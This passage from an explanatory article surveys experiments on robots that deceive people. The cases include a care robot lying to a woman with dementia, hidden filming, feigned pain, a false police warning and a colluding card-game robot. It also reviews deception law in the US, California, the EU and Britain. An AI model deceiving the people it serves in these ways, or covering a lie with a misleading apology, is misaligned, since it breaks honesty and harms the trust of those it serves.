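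Kneer has some evidence that people mean such words literally. In earlier work with Michael Stuart, participants were given the option of saying that a machine "knew" something only in a manner of speaking, and most declined it. But people's judgments also depend on the setting. Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people who accepted a machine's painting as art still denied that the machine had wanted to paint. Malle and colleagues found that people thought it less wrong for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Kneer therefore calls for replications with other stories, pictures of the robot and real robots.

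### A kind lie, a hidden camera and a sore back

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) used cases with more at stake than Ken's lie, which only protects a manager from an interruption. They recruited participants online and analysed answers from 498, each of whom read one of three stories. Each story illustrated one of Danaher's types of deception.

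- **External state deception.** Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago and that hearing this may hurt her. It tells her that he will be home soon.
- **Hidden state deception.** Alex rents a holiday house in an area where there have been robberies. A robot housekeeper appears only to clean, but it films as it works, including while Alex is there.
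- **Superficial state deception.** Researchers place a robot in a home goods store to see how the staff adjust to it. While it helps Anita carry a couch, it says that it will be sore tomorrow, although it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive, with "not sure" as an option, and explained in their own words how they would justify it. Three researchers sorted the explanations into themes.

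| | Lie to Maria | Hidden camera | Feigned soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called it deceptive | 93 of 169 | 117 of 161 | 92 of 166 |
| Gave one of the common justifications | 98 | 38 | 45 |
| Said it was not justifiable | 10 | 58 | 38 |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, yet their average approval of the two differed by 62 points. Evidently they don't take "deceptive" to mean "wrong". Most people therefore don't need a care-home manager to defend a kind falsehood by denying that it deceives anyone, since many of them will call it deceptive and approve of it anyway.

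Approval of the lie to Maria varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points on a 200-point scale, so a sizable minority must have disapproved. Oddly, 76 of the 169 people who read about a plain falsehood said that it was not deceptive or were unsure. Fourteen remarked that the robot was only following its program or couldn't deceive, which may partly explain this.

Most justifications named a goal that the participant thought more important than honesty, much as in Isaac and Bridewell's account of ulterior motives. For Maria, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. For the camera, 23 suggested that the reason was safety or the robberies, and 15 that it was checking the quality of the cleaning. Almost everyone who justified the store robot's behaviour said that it was trying to bond with its co-workers. But the question was "How would you justify what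 the robot did?", and a person can offer a justification without finding it good enough.

Rosero and colleagues had expected more uncertainty about the feigned soreness, since philosophers disagree about whether a show of feeling is deceptive, but they didn't find it. Thirty-eight people were unsure about the feigned soreness, the same number as for the lie to Maria, and 32 were unsure about the camera.

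The comparison between types is weaker than it looks because each type had only one story. The lie to Maria was kind, the camera invaded a guest's privacy, and the robot that pretended to be sore left someone else with its work. Any of these details could explain the ratings. Lying to a customer about a faulty product would also be external state deception, and few people would approve of a robot that did it. A fair comparison would keep the robot, the house and the person who gains the same, and vary only whether the robot lies about something outside itself, fakes a feeling or hides a capacity.

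It is also unclear what some participants were rating. When Rosero and colleagues asked which behaviour participants had in mind, 110 of those who read about Maria explicitly named the lie, 97 named the recording and 120 named the expressions of pain. The others answered more vaguely or mentioned something else.

### Whom people hold responsible

Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. In the holiday house story, 111 of the 161 participants named the property's owner or manager, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, about three-quarters of participants named nobody else. Those who did name someone else usually chose a programmer (36 participants in Maria's story and 21 in the store story).

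According to the paper's abstract, people attribute the hidden recording more to the designers than to the robot, but in the paper's counts, participants attributed it more often to the deployer. They seem to have looked for whoever stood to gain, which is a sensible reading of the story because a property owner, unlike a distant engineer, has an obvious use for secret film of guests.

Of the three settings, the store is the closest to Sam's, because in both, researchers put a robot among people to see how they would respond, and the robot said things about itself to build a relationship with them. One of the 166 participants named the researchers as deceivers, while 17 named Anita or her co-workers. If readers of Sam's story reacted in the same way, they would blame the robot rather than the laboratory. However, the store story includes little about what the researchers intended, and participants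 may have pictured them as observers.

Many people recognized that someone had programmed the robot but did not consider that person a deceiver. Of the participants who mentioned the store robot's programming, 62 percent named nobody besides the robot as a deceiver. Rosero and colleagues connect this with research by Gratch and Fast on people who escape some of the blame by acting through an intermediary. In one of those experiments, students who received harsh feedback while preparing for an exam blamed an AI agent that someone had programmed beforehand less than an avatar they believed a person was controlling live.

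Kneer warns that people who blame a robot may blame the person who used it too little. Experiments by Kneer and Stuart found this effect. A company could therefore benefit from making its robot seem more like an independent agent, even though a judge would trace the robot's words back to the company.

One experiment on exercise robots suggests otherwise. Katie Winkle and colleagues found that people gave a robot more responsibility for advising patients when it talked in a humanlike way, without giving the human therapist any less. One party can therefore gain responsibility without another losing it. Unlike the programmer of Maria's robot, the therapist was also a visible person with a recognised duty.

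None of these questions measures quite what a judge needs to know. A person may deserve little blame despite having "engaged in deceptive behaviors", or may be to blame for carelessness without having deceived anyone, like the workshop in Porto that forgot to correct its robot's script. Researchers could ask participants separately who knew the statement was false, who benefited from it and who should have prevented it.

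### When the robot deceives the participant

In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) reviewed experiments in which robots deceived the participants. They left out studies in which people judged a robot that deceived somebody else in an imagined scene. They kept 16 studies from 439 records. These studies were published between 2010 and 2023 and had 2,663 participants in total, with 1,565 in one study and 14 in the smallest. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers did not combine the results into one estimate.

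People may react to the manner of a deception as much as to its content. Elaine Short and colleagues (2010) had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. In some games the robot cheated by announcing the wrong result, and in others by changing its gesture after seeing the student's hand. Students who saw the gesture change called it cheating and described the robot with active verbs, as something that wanted to win. Those who heard the false announcement more often attributed it to a mistake or a design flaw.

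A false statement is the standard case of a lie, yet these students easily excused it as a malfunction, because machines often get things wrong. They found the changed gesture harder to excuse because it came just when it would help the robot. People may never accuse a robot that lies to them of lying, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that it was honest.

Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging, but students also judged the cheating robot's character more harshly. In other studies in the review, players found robots that moved misleadingly in games more amusing or more intelligent, but trusted them less. When a robot denied its mistake and blamed its human partner, however, the 14 participants gave it fewer tokens in a trust game, rated it as less friendly and kind, and did not rate it as more intelligent.

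The review also gives the results of Shim and Arkin's experiment, in which a robot cheered wrong answers. The 34 participants, whose average age was 69, reported differences in frustration, time pressure and effort between false encouragement and accurate feedback. They performed no better with the false encouragement, so the experiment gives clinics no reason to use it to improve performance.

After the experiment, Shim and Arkin's participants found it hard to say whether robots may deceive people in general. They accepted deception slightly more often when they were asked about a specific setting, such as medicine or search and rescue, and told that only humans would benefit. In another study, 24 students played a game in which a robot secretly evened out the number of wins. They were more tolerant of that robot's deception than of deception by robots in general, and learning about it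 did not discourage them from playing again. Asking people whether "robots should always be honest" may therefore overstate how much they will object to a particular harmless deception.

The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. Many participants came from universities, and few studies looked at robots that mislead by leaving something out, which is a large part of the complaint about Sam. The review also counts some behaviour as deception that a stricter definition would exclude. In one study, people trusted a robot less after it gave incorrect suggestions in a memory game, but they would presumably also have trusted it less if it had just been bad at the game.

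### Apologies after a lie

In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard studied what a robot can say after a person discovers that it lied. Participants drove a car in a simulated emergency, and a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead to keep their speed down. Twenty people took part in person and 341 took part online.

In their review, Esposito and colleagues report that 45 percent complied in person and 31 percent online. They suggest that people may defer more to a robot in the same room, but the in-person figure is only nine of 20 people, so the gap could easily be chance. They also write that only 11 percent of drivers in a baseline study without a robot exceeded the speed limit. They cite this as evidence that the lie worked, which makes sense only if 11 percent is the share who kept to the limit.

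Afterwards the drivers learned that there had been no police. The robot then responded in one of five ways:

- it made no apology;
- it apologised without admitting that it had deceived them;
- it apologised and admitted the deception;
- it made an emotional apology;
- it apologised and explained why it had deceived them.

Trust fell regardless of what the robot said. Rogers said in a press release carried by Nanowerk (2023) that the group had always found the same loss of trust in its earlier work, even when the robot lied for the person's benefit.

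Online, the apology without an admission affected trust differently from the other responses, but the review is inconsistent about the direction. Its table shows a significantly smaller change in trust after this apology, while according to its text, trust itself ended up lower. The table fits Rogers, Webber and Howard's conclusion that this apology limited the damage best, although no response restored trust completely.

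Research on human trust distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity, which may explain this. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, studied a robot that broke people's trust during a competitive game and then tried to repair it. They illustrate the distinction with an accountant who files a client's taxes wrongly, either because he doesn't know the tax code or on purpose. An apology suits the first case better because it implies that he will improve, whereas in the second it confirms that he is dishonest. Similarly, a driver can assume that a sensor failed if the robot says only "I'm sorry", but not if it admits to deceiving her.

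If this is right, the most effective apology worked by misleading people about why the robot had given them false information about the police, even though the apology itself contained nothing false. A designer who chose it because it scored best would be choosing a second deception to cover the first. The study measured how much people trusted the robot, but not whether that trust was justified. It would be better to ask drivers how likely the robot is to give them false information again, and to compare their answers with what it is programmed to do.

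Rosero (2023), a study of 1,565 people, found that people placed less moral blame on robots that justified their actions by mentioning mental states, such as wanting something. Esposito and colleagues also class these justifications as deception, because the robot was pretending to want things. The justifications may make people more forgiving by giving them a false picture of the robot.

Apologies for other robot failures repaired trust in some experiments, didn't in about as many, and made matters worse in one. When a robot apologises for bad advice or unsafe behaviour, the person already knows that something went wrong, but the effect of an apology for a lie also depends on how much it reveals.

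### Two lamps and a card game

The loss of trust may extend to robots that had no part in the deception. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) tested this with two robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. Forty-eight people, mostly young adults, played a computerised version of "Find the Lady", betting chocolate coins on which of three cards was the ace. One robot, the Dealer, played against the participants and appeared to shuffle the cards. The other, the Advisor, recommended a card by pressing a button.

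The Advisor was right in each of the first nine rounds. The tenth was double or nothing. The Advisor was right again for half of the players, but it pointed to the wrong card for the others, and they lost everything they had won. The two lamps then turned towards each other and bobbed together in celebration.

Of the 24 players who lost, 16 told an interviewer that the Advisor had worked with the Dealer to deceive them. One said it had "back-stabbed" her. Only two described the bad tip as a simple mistake. A researcher outside the room was operating both lamps, but nobody in the interviews seems to have accused the researcher.

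The players who lost also gave more negative answers about robots in general on all three parts of a standard questionnaire. The difference was large on two parts, which covered dealing with robots and robots' influence on society. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 losing players who talked about robots in general were negative, compared with one of 22 in the other group. This is the best evidence among these studies that one deception can damage the reputation of robots that weren't involved. None of the studies tested Sætra's further worry that people might also come to distrust one another.

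The experiment cannot separate the effect of the deception from the effect of losing. Everyone the robots cheated also lost all their winnings at the last moment, and everyone else won. People who have just lost a bet on a machine's advice may think worse of machines even if they believe the advice was honest. The two lamps also celebrated the player's loss, which could offend someone who had noticed no plot. The experiment could have included a third group who lost after the Advisor gave the same wrong tip and then drooped in disappointment. If those players blamed a mistake and kept their good opinion of robots, the harm would have come from the perceived betrayal.

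Some of the other results are also less certain than the paper implies. Players who lost placed the two robots closer together on a diagram of relationships and rated the Advisor as less warm. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for each result, but its test statistics correspond to about 0.06 and 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. The players answered right after losing, and Heimann Saadon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be temporary.

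The lamps still make a useful comparison with Ken because these players, unlike Kneer's participants, were told nothing about what the robot thought. Most of the losers supplied a motive themselves, based on a few movements and their own loss. People may accuse a machine of deceiving them even if it has no face or humanlike speech.

### Teasing people with an ice cream cone

Turkish ice cream sellers are known for holding out a cone on a long rod and pulling it away as the customer reaches for it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. It bounces the cone from side to side, twists it out of reach, swings it in wide arcs and waves it overhead before offering it. Each trick gives the person a false expectation, for about a second, of where the cone will be.

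The researchers reported results from 90 people. Each participant received the cone twice, once directly and once after the tricks, in random order, and rated each handover on seven-point scales. The researchers had told them that a robot would hand them an object but had not mentioned teasing.

People rated the teasing handover as more deceptive, and also more pleasant, challenging and engaging. They rated the robot as slightly more competent and themselves as much less competent. But they rated it as less reliable, transparent, benevolent and ethical, and they felt less safe. Taking the cone in the end made no significant difference to how safe they felt. Halving or doubling the length of the tricks made no significant difference to any rating.

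Some of the fall in trust is justified, because a robot that pulls a cone away is an unreliable way to get one. People who rate it as unreliable haven't necessarily lost faith in it as a partner in a game. The lower ratings for ethics and benevolence, however, suggest that some people didn't take the tricks purely as play. But the drop in ethics ratings was the smallest of the losses, and it wasn't significant for the group that saw the shortest routine.

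Kim and colleagues also asked how much people would pay for an ice cream from the robot. Overall, the tricks made no difference to the price people offered. The group that saw the longest routine offered $9.87 after the teasing handover and $4.59 after the direct one, but this may not show that longer teasing makes people willing to pay more. All three groups saw the same direct handover, and their average offers for it still ranged from $4.51 to $8.06.

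The routine differs from Sam's story in ways that explain why people could enjoy it. After each trick, the person sees that she still doesn't have the cone and can change her expectation at once. By the third trick she knows the robot is playing with her, and she can walk away. Someone who hears a matched story may never discover why the robot chose it. Kim and colleagues recommend playful deception only for settings such as entertainment and hospitality, and warn that the loss of trust would probably be unacceptable in health care or transport.

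### Whether popular judgement settles the matter

The way people ordinarily use a word is direct evidence of what it means. Carson appeals to what most people would call a lie, and Kneer's experiment is a way to check such appeals. If nearly everyone calls the robot receptionist's statement a lie, a philosopher who says that robots can't lie has to explain why they do. She might say that they are speaking loosely, or that they accepted the story's claim that the robot had thoughts, but she can't say that the word plainly excludes machines.

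Approval is weaker evidence about what is right. The people who approved of the lie to Maria were not the ones being lied to, and their average age was 37. Their story also settled most of the facts that would be in doubt in a real home. In the story, the truth might bring back painful memories, silence wouldn't work, and the robot couldn't ask her doctor each time. The story never mentioned asking Maria to talk about her husband, which might have comforted her without a lie. Abdool's condition about plausible alternatives could therefore have almost no effect on people's judgments.

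Still, a survey can serve as a rough version of Bok's test of publicity if participants can imagine themselves in the deceived person's place. An average approval of −74.6 for the hidden camera is strong evidence that guests would not agree to it if asked. Participants could easily imagine being in Alex's place, since almost anyone might rent a holiday house, but few could imagine being a woman with advanced dementia.

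Widespread disapproval also counts against deception in its own right. If people stop trusting robots after discovering a lie, the deployer has to take that into account even if he thinks they are overreacting. But a lack of complaints doesn't show that a practice is acceptable, because people may not have discovered it.

*What Should a Robot Do?* (2024), by Rogers, Webber and colleagues, compared advice from people and from language models on whether a robot should deceive someone in various dilemmas. The advice from both largely agreed when the risks were high, putting safety first, and diverged more when the risks were low. Designers most need advice about low-risk situations, because social robots spend most of their time in them, but that is where the models would have been least useful as a substitute for surveying people. Newer models may match people's answers better, which would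 make them a cheaper alternative to a survey but would not make their answers more authoritative.

The people with most at stake are still largely missing from the research. The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) describes a meeting planned to explore deceptive robot behaviour that is ethically acceptable and respects the autonomy of older people, patients and children. The review includes a few studies with older adults, but they had between 14 and 34 participants and mostly concerned robots that showed emotion or gave encouragement. Researchers would learn more about whether the lie to Maria is acceptable by asking people in the early stages of dementia than by asking several hundred more healthy adults.

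### The missing test of a changed story

None of these studies directly tests how people judge a robot that tells two people different things because of who they are. Ken, Maria's robot and the police-warning robot each make one false statement to one person, and participants judge that statement. Sanoubari's experiment had a robot that changed its story in this way, but it measured how long people helped the robot. Bickmore's experiment asked people about dishonesty but didn't give them different stories to suit their backgrounds.

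Winkle and colleagues tested three versions of an exercise robot. One told users that it shared their preferences, for example for exercising alone or with other people. Another expressed pleasure at meeting and working with the user, and the third made no social conversation. In two studies, with 92 and 121 participants, people did more voluntary repetitions with the sociable robots than with the plain one. A robot that claims to share every user's preferences bases what it says about itself on what it has learned about the listener, so it has to contradict itself when users' preferences differ.

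Most participants thought the robot they met was either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way. Those who heard it claim to share their preferences were more certain about whether it was likely to be deceptive than those who heard it express pleasure. When people compared several of the robots, the vast majority said that none was deceptive, often because they thought a robot is only a machine. This gives Sam's defenders some support. But as Esposito and colleagues describe the experiment, it compared styles of conversation and did not test how a user who liked exercising alone would react to hearing the robot tell the next person that it loved company.

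An inexpensive vignette study could fill part of this gap. One group would read that a robot in a shopping mall tells a woman from Porto that it comes from Porto, and that she stays to help it. A second group would also read that it tells people from Osaka that it comes from Osaka. A third would read both statements and learn that both are true, because the robot was designed in one city and assembled in the other. All three groups would then say whether the robot lied, whether it deceived the woman, whether they approved and who else was responsible.

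If the second group judged the robot more harshly than the first, the change of story would matter to people, as well as the individual statements. If the third group judged it just as harshly as the second, people would object to the tailoring even when the statements were true. Every version should name the scriptwriter and the deployer, since participants can hardly blame people it doesn't mention.

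Unlike the passersby, readers in such a study would see both versions side by side. Their answers would predict how people react when they discover the change, but not what anyone believed while talking to the robot. To learn how discovery affects behaviour, researchers could show passersby the other script after they had helped, then count how many stopped when the robot called to them again the next day.

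## How law and standards define deception by a machine

Regulators and courts apply written tests for deception by robots, and public disapproval alone has no legal force. The tests differ mainly in whether they require intent to mislead and whether they require actual harm. None of the tests below requires a finding about the robot's mind, because the responsible party is always a person or company that makes or uses the robot.

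### The American consumer test

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-element test for deception that it drew from earlier cases, and the FTC (2016) restated the test in a policy on disguised advertisements.

For the FTC, deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, even if it has not misled anyone yet. The FTC judges the overall impression, including images and sounds, so a robot's face and voice could count as well as its words. An omission counts if it leaves people with a false expectation, but a seller need not volunteer everything that buyers would find useful.

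If a claim is only implied, the FTC may need evidence that people inferred it. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaskans had made them by hand. The FTC would face the same difficulty with a robot that only spoke with a Porto accent, but not with one that said "I come from Porto", because that robot would have made the claim explicitly.

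The practice must also be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A seller isn't liable just because a few people think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but it can be liable if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people. If the seller targets a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the FTC considers how the practice would affect a reasonable member of that group. A company that marketed a robot cat for people with dementia therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that most adults would recognise the cat as a machine.

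Finally, the matter must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it doesn't ask whether people's preferences are sensible. If shoppers would rather buy from a local firm, a seller can't defend a false claim to be local by arguing that the goods are just as good. The letter also cites a legal commentary that includes "sentimental" considerations among those people regard as important, and a shared home town could be one such consideration.

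The test depends on the effect on the listener, as Tarsney's does, and none of these elements concerns the seller's intent. A company therefore could not escape liability by dividing the knowledge and the intent between its departments. Intent can still help to prove a case. For example, the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it.

The test requires very little harm. According to the FTC's letter, injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept", because a consumer who would have chosen differently has been injured. Fair (2019), in an outline of FTC law, adds that the agency need not prove actual injury. A company therefore has little room to argue that a deception benefited the consumer. If a clinic's robot overpraises a patient and he books another exercise course as a result, the praise may be deceptive even if the course helps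 him.

The FTC also has rules on opinions and unsupported claims that suit talking robots well. A claim phrased as an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it. A shop robot that tells every customer it prefers the coat she is holding has no such opinion, and the shop may not have one either. The shop could reply that this is puffery, exaggerated praise that customers don't take seriously, and whether that defense worked would depend on whether customers relied on the praise. The FTC also treats an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it. A company that advertised its household robot's reports about the front door would need grounds for trusting them, regardless of whether a false report was a lie or mere indifference to the truth.

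### California's two approaches

California's bot law of 2018 does require intent. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, nobody may use a bot to communicate online with a person in California if

- the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity;
- the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication;
- the further aim is to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

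Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under this section, even if everything else the bot says is false. The 2026 edition of Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* still gives the 2018 wording.

California's bot law covers few social robots. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the law's definition of a bot as an "automated online account" whose actions are substantially not the result of a person. A robot standing in a shopping mall isn't obviously an online account. A robot with a hidden human operator falls outside the definition because a person chooses what it does. Schwartz (2019) notes that bots offering a public service are largely unaffected, since they don't try to influence purchases or votes.

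California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If such a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give clear notice that it is artificial, whether or not the operator intends to mislead. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is artificial at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. A care-home robot that runs on a language model could fall under this law if it talks to the same resident every evening.

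China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 included a duty to tell users that they were dealing with AI. It also restricted what the AI could tell them, prohibiting emotional manipulation and false promises that seriously affect what users do.

### The European ban on deceptive techniques

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright. *Article 5* bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if several conditions are met together. The technique must

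- have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- cause someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- do so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators added the words "or the effect" so that the ban would cover changes in behaviour that nobody had intended. A robot that learned in training to claim each listener's home town as its own might therefore meet that condition, even though no one had planned it. The word "purposefully" makes this less certain, because if it applies to "deceptive" as well as "manipulative", someone may need to have chosen the technique on purpose, even without intending its effect.

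The requirement of harm excludes far more cases. The FTC treats a changed choice as an injury in itself, but Article 5 requires further harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the Act's ban, says significant harms include sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. A companion robot that lied to a lonely man until he spent his savings on upgrades could cause such harm. A robot that only told him it had missed him probably would not, so that lie would be lawful under Article 5 whether or not it did him any good.

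The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* recommend a narrow reading because these bans carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, so companies have little guidance beyond the Act's text and the guidelines.

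### The European duty to identify a machine

Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, a provider must design an AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The duty doesn't depend on intent or harm. It doesn't apply if the system's nature is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The article also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public can use them to report a crime.

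The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems covered. A robot needs no notice if it is obviously a machine, which depends on how visible its mechanical parts are and how closely it resembles a living creature. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives a dancing robot with exposed machinery as an obvious case, while the Commission gives a lifelike robotic pet as one that needs a notice. The Commission also thinks a provider can't rely on the exception for obvious cases if the system's users include vulnerable people to whom its nature is less obvious. Since children and people with dementia visit shopping malls, even a fairly mechanical-looking robot there may need a notice.

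A spoken statement at the start of the conversation can satisfy the duty to disclose, but a line in the terms and conditions can't. The European Commission expects companion systems and systems for vulnerable people to need periodic reminders, and it says that any system must disclose its nature when someone asks. A talking robot seal therefore could not answer that question with another question, as the relative did when asked about Paro. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

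The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not delay this duty. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they entered into force on 27 July and postponed several other deadlines, but Article 50 still applied from 2 August. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one grace period, which gives providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. It also lists fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) reports that new Article 5 bans on AI that generates certain realistic images take effect on the same date. Neither December change affects what a robot may tell a listener about its past.

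### British principles and a design standard

In 2010, a group of experts convened by Britain's research councils drew up five principles for robotics, which have no legal force. Under one of them, which Sharkey and Sharkey quote, robots should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent. "To exploit" could describe either the designer's purpose or the result. A robot cat that comforts a resident without taking advantage of her may satisfy the first half of the principle but violate the second if she can't tell that it is a machine.

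BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution first published in 2016, treats deception as a hazard. Designers should identify it, estimate the risk and reduce it. The guide includes unintentional deception, so a designer can't dismiss the hazard because nobody meant to fool anyone. The guide is voluntary, but a company that followed it would have a written record of the false beliefs it had foreseen, which a judge could ask to see.

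### Sam under each test

Sanoubari's experiment was Canadian and predates the AI Act by years. To compare the tests, suppose someone repeated it today in California and Lisbon, with scripts that made false claims about the robot's origin. Suppose also that a coffee shop used the same scripts to keep passersby talking until they bought something.

| Test | Must someone intend to mislead? | What harm must there be? | The experiment | The coffee shop |
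|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | No | A choice that people would probably not have made otherwise | Probably not covered, since nobody is selling anything | Deceptive if the story is likely to affect purchases |
| California's bot law | Yes | None, but the aim must be a sale or a vote | Not covered | Probably not covered, since the robot is plainly a machine and not an online account |
| California's companion chatbot law | No | None | Not covered, since there is no lasting relationship | Not covered, for the same reason |
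| EU Article 5 | Perhaps, because of "purposefully" | Significant harm | Not prohibited | Not prohibited unless the purchases do serious damage |
| EU Article 50 | No | None | Exempt if it is purely research | The robot's provider must ensure a notice if it is an AI system and this isn't obvious |
| British principle | Unclear | Exploitation of vulnerable users | Depends on who stops to help | Depends on who stops to buy |
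| BS 8611 | No | A risk is enough | A hazard to reduce | A hazard to reduce |

The FTC's answers differ because its test protects consumers, and Sam's passersby gave their time but bought nothing. The coffee shop could not undo the deception by having the robot admit it at the till. The FTC has found deception where encyclopaedia salespeople misrepresented why they were calling, even though customers learned the truth before they paid. Sam's study template also misled people at first contact and gave the explanation later. Research ethics may permit that, but the FTC would not accept it from a shop.

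One reason the experiment may be exempt from the AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, is that its robot may not count as an AI system. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A robot that plays whichever fixed script an operator selects may not do that. If it doesn't, it could mislead people without coming under the Act, although consumer law would still apply to the shop.

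The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In the Commission's example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI's speech from a person's need not tell participants what they are talking to. The exemption would end if the coffee shop borrowed the researchers' robot. The Commission adds that exempt researchers must still follow ethical standards and data protection law.

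How the robot learned where people came from could matter more than what it told them. If an AI system sorted passersby into categories by their faces or voices, Article 50 would generally require the deployer to tell them that the system was operating. If the system inferred their race this way, another ban in Article 5 would apply. A notice about sorting would address the complaint about Sam more closely than a notice that Sam is a machine, because it would reveal that the robot had learned something about the listener. But the Commission doesn't require the notice to give the system's purpose, so the passerby would learn that the robot had classified her, but not that it had picked its home town to match. The deployer wouldn't need to give this notice if she had told the robot where she came from.

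### What "this is a machine" leaves untouched

The notice for interactive systems has to disclose only that the robot is artificial, which Sam's passersby could already see. A woman from Porto might hear the robot say "I am an AI system" and then "I come from Porto", and believe both. She could still be wrong about who built the robot and whether it would tell the next person the same story.

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. The Commission would also require it to disclose whom it is acting for. If a recruiting robot counted as an agent, the passerby would learn which charity wanted her time, but not where the robot was made. Knowing the charity could correct a mistaken belief about the people behind the robot.

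Disclosure also has different legal effects in different places. Disclosing a bot ends liability under the relevant section of California's bot law. The FTC warns that a disclaimer may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. The European Commission likewise states that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a use lawful, and that EU consumer law still prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics. A robot's false claim about where a shop's coffee came from could plainly break that rule, but a lie about its own origin is harder to fit under it unless the shop is selling the robot.

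The robot would have to say something like "I tell people from different places different stories" to correct the belief that most concerns Sam's critics. None of these laws expressly requires this disclosure. The FTC could treat the omission as deceptive, but only if reasonable shoppers assumed that everyone heard the same story and were likely to buy something because of that assumption.
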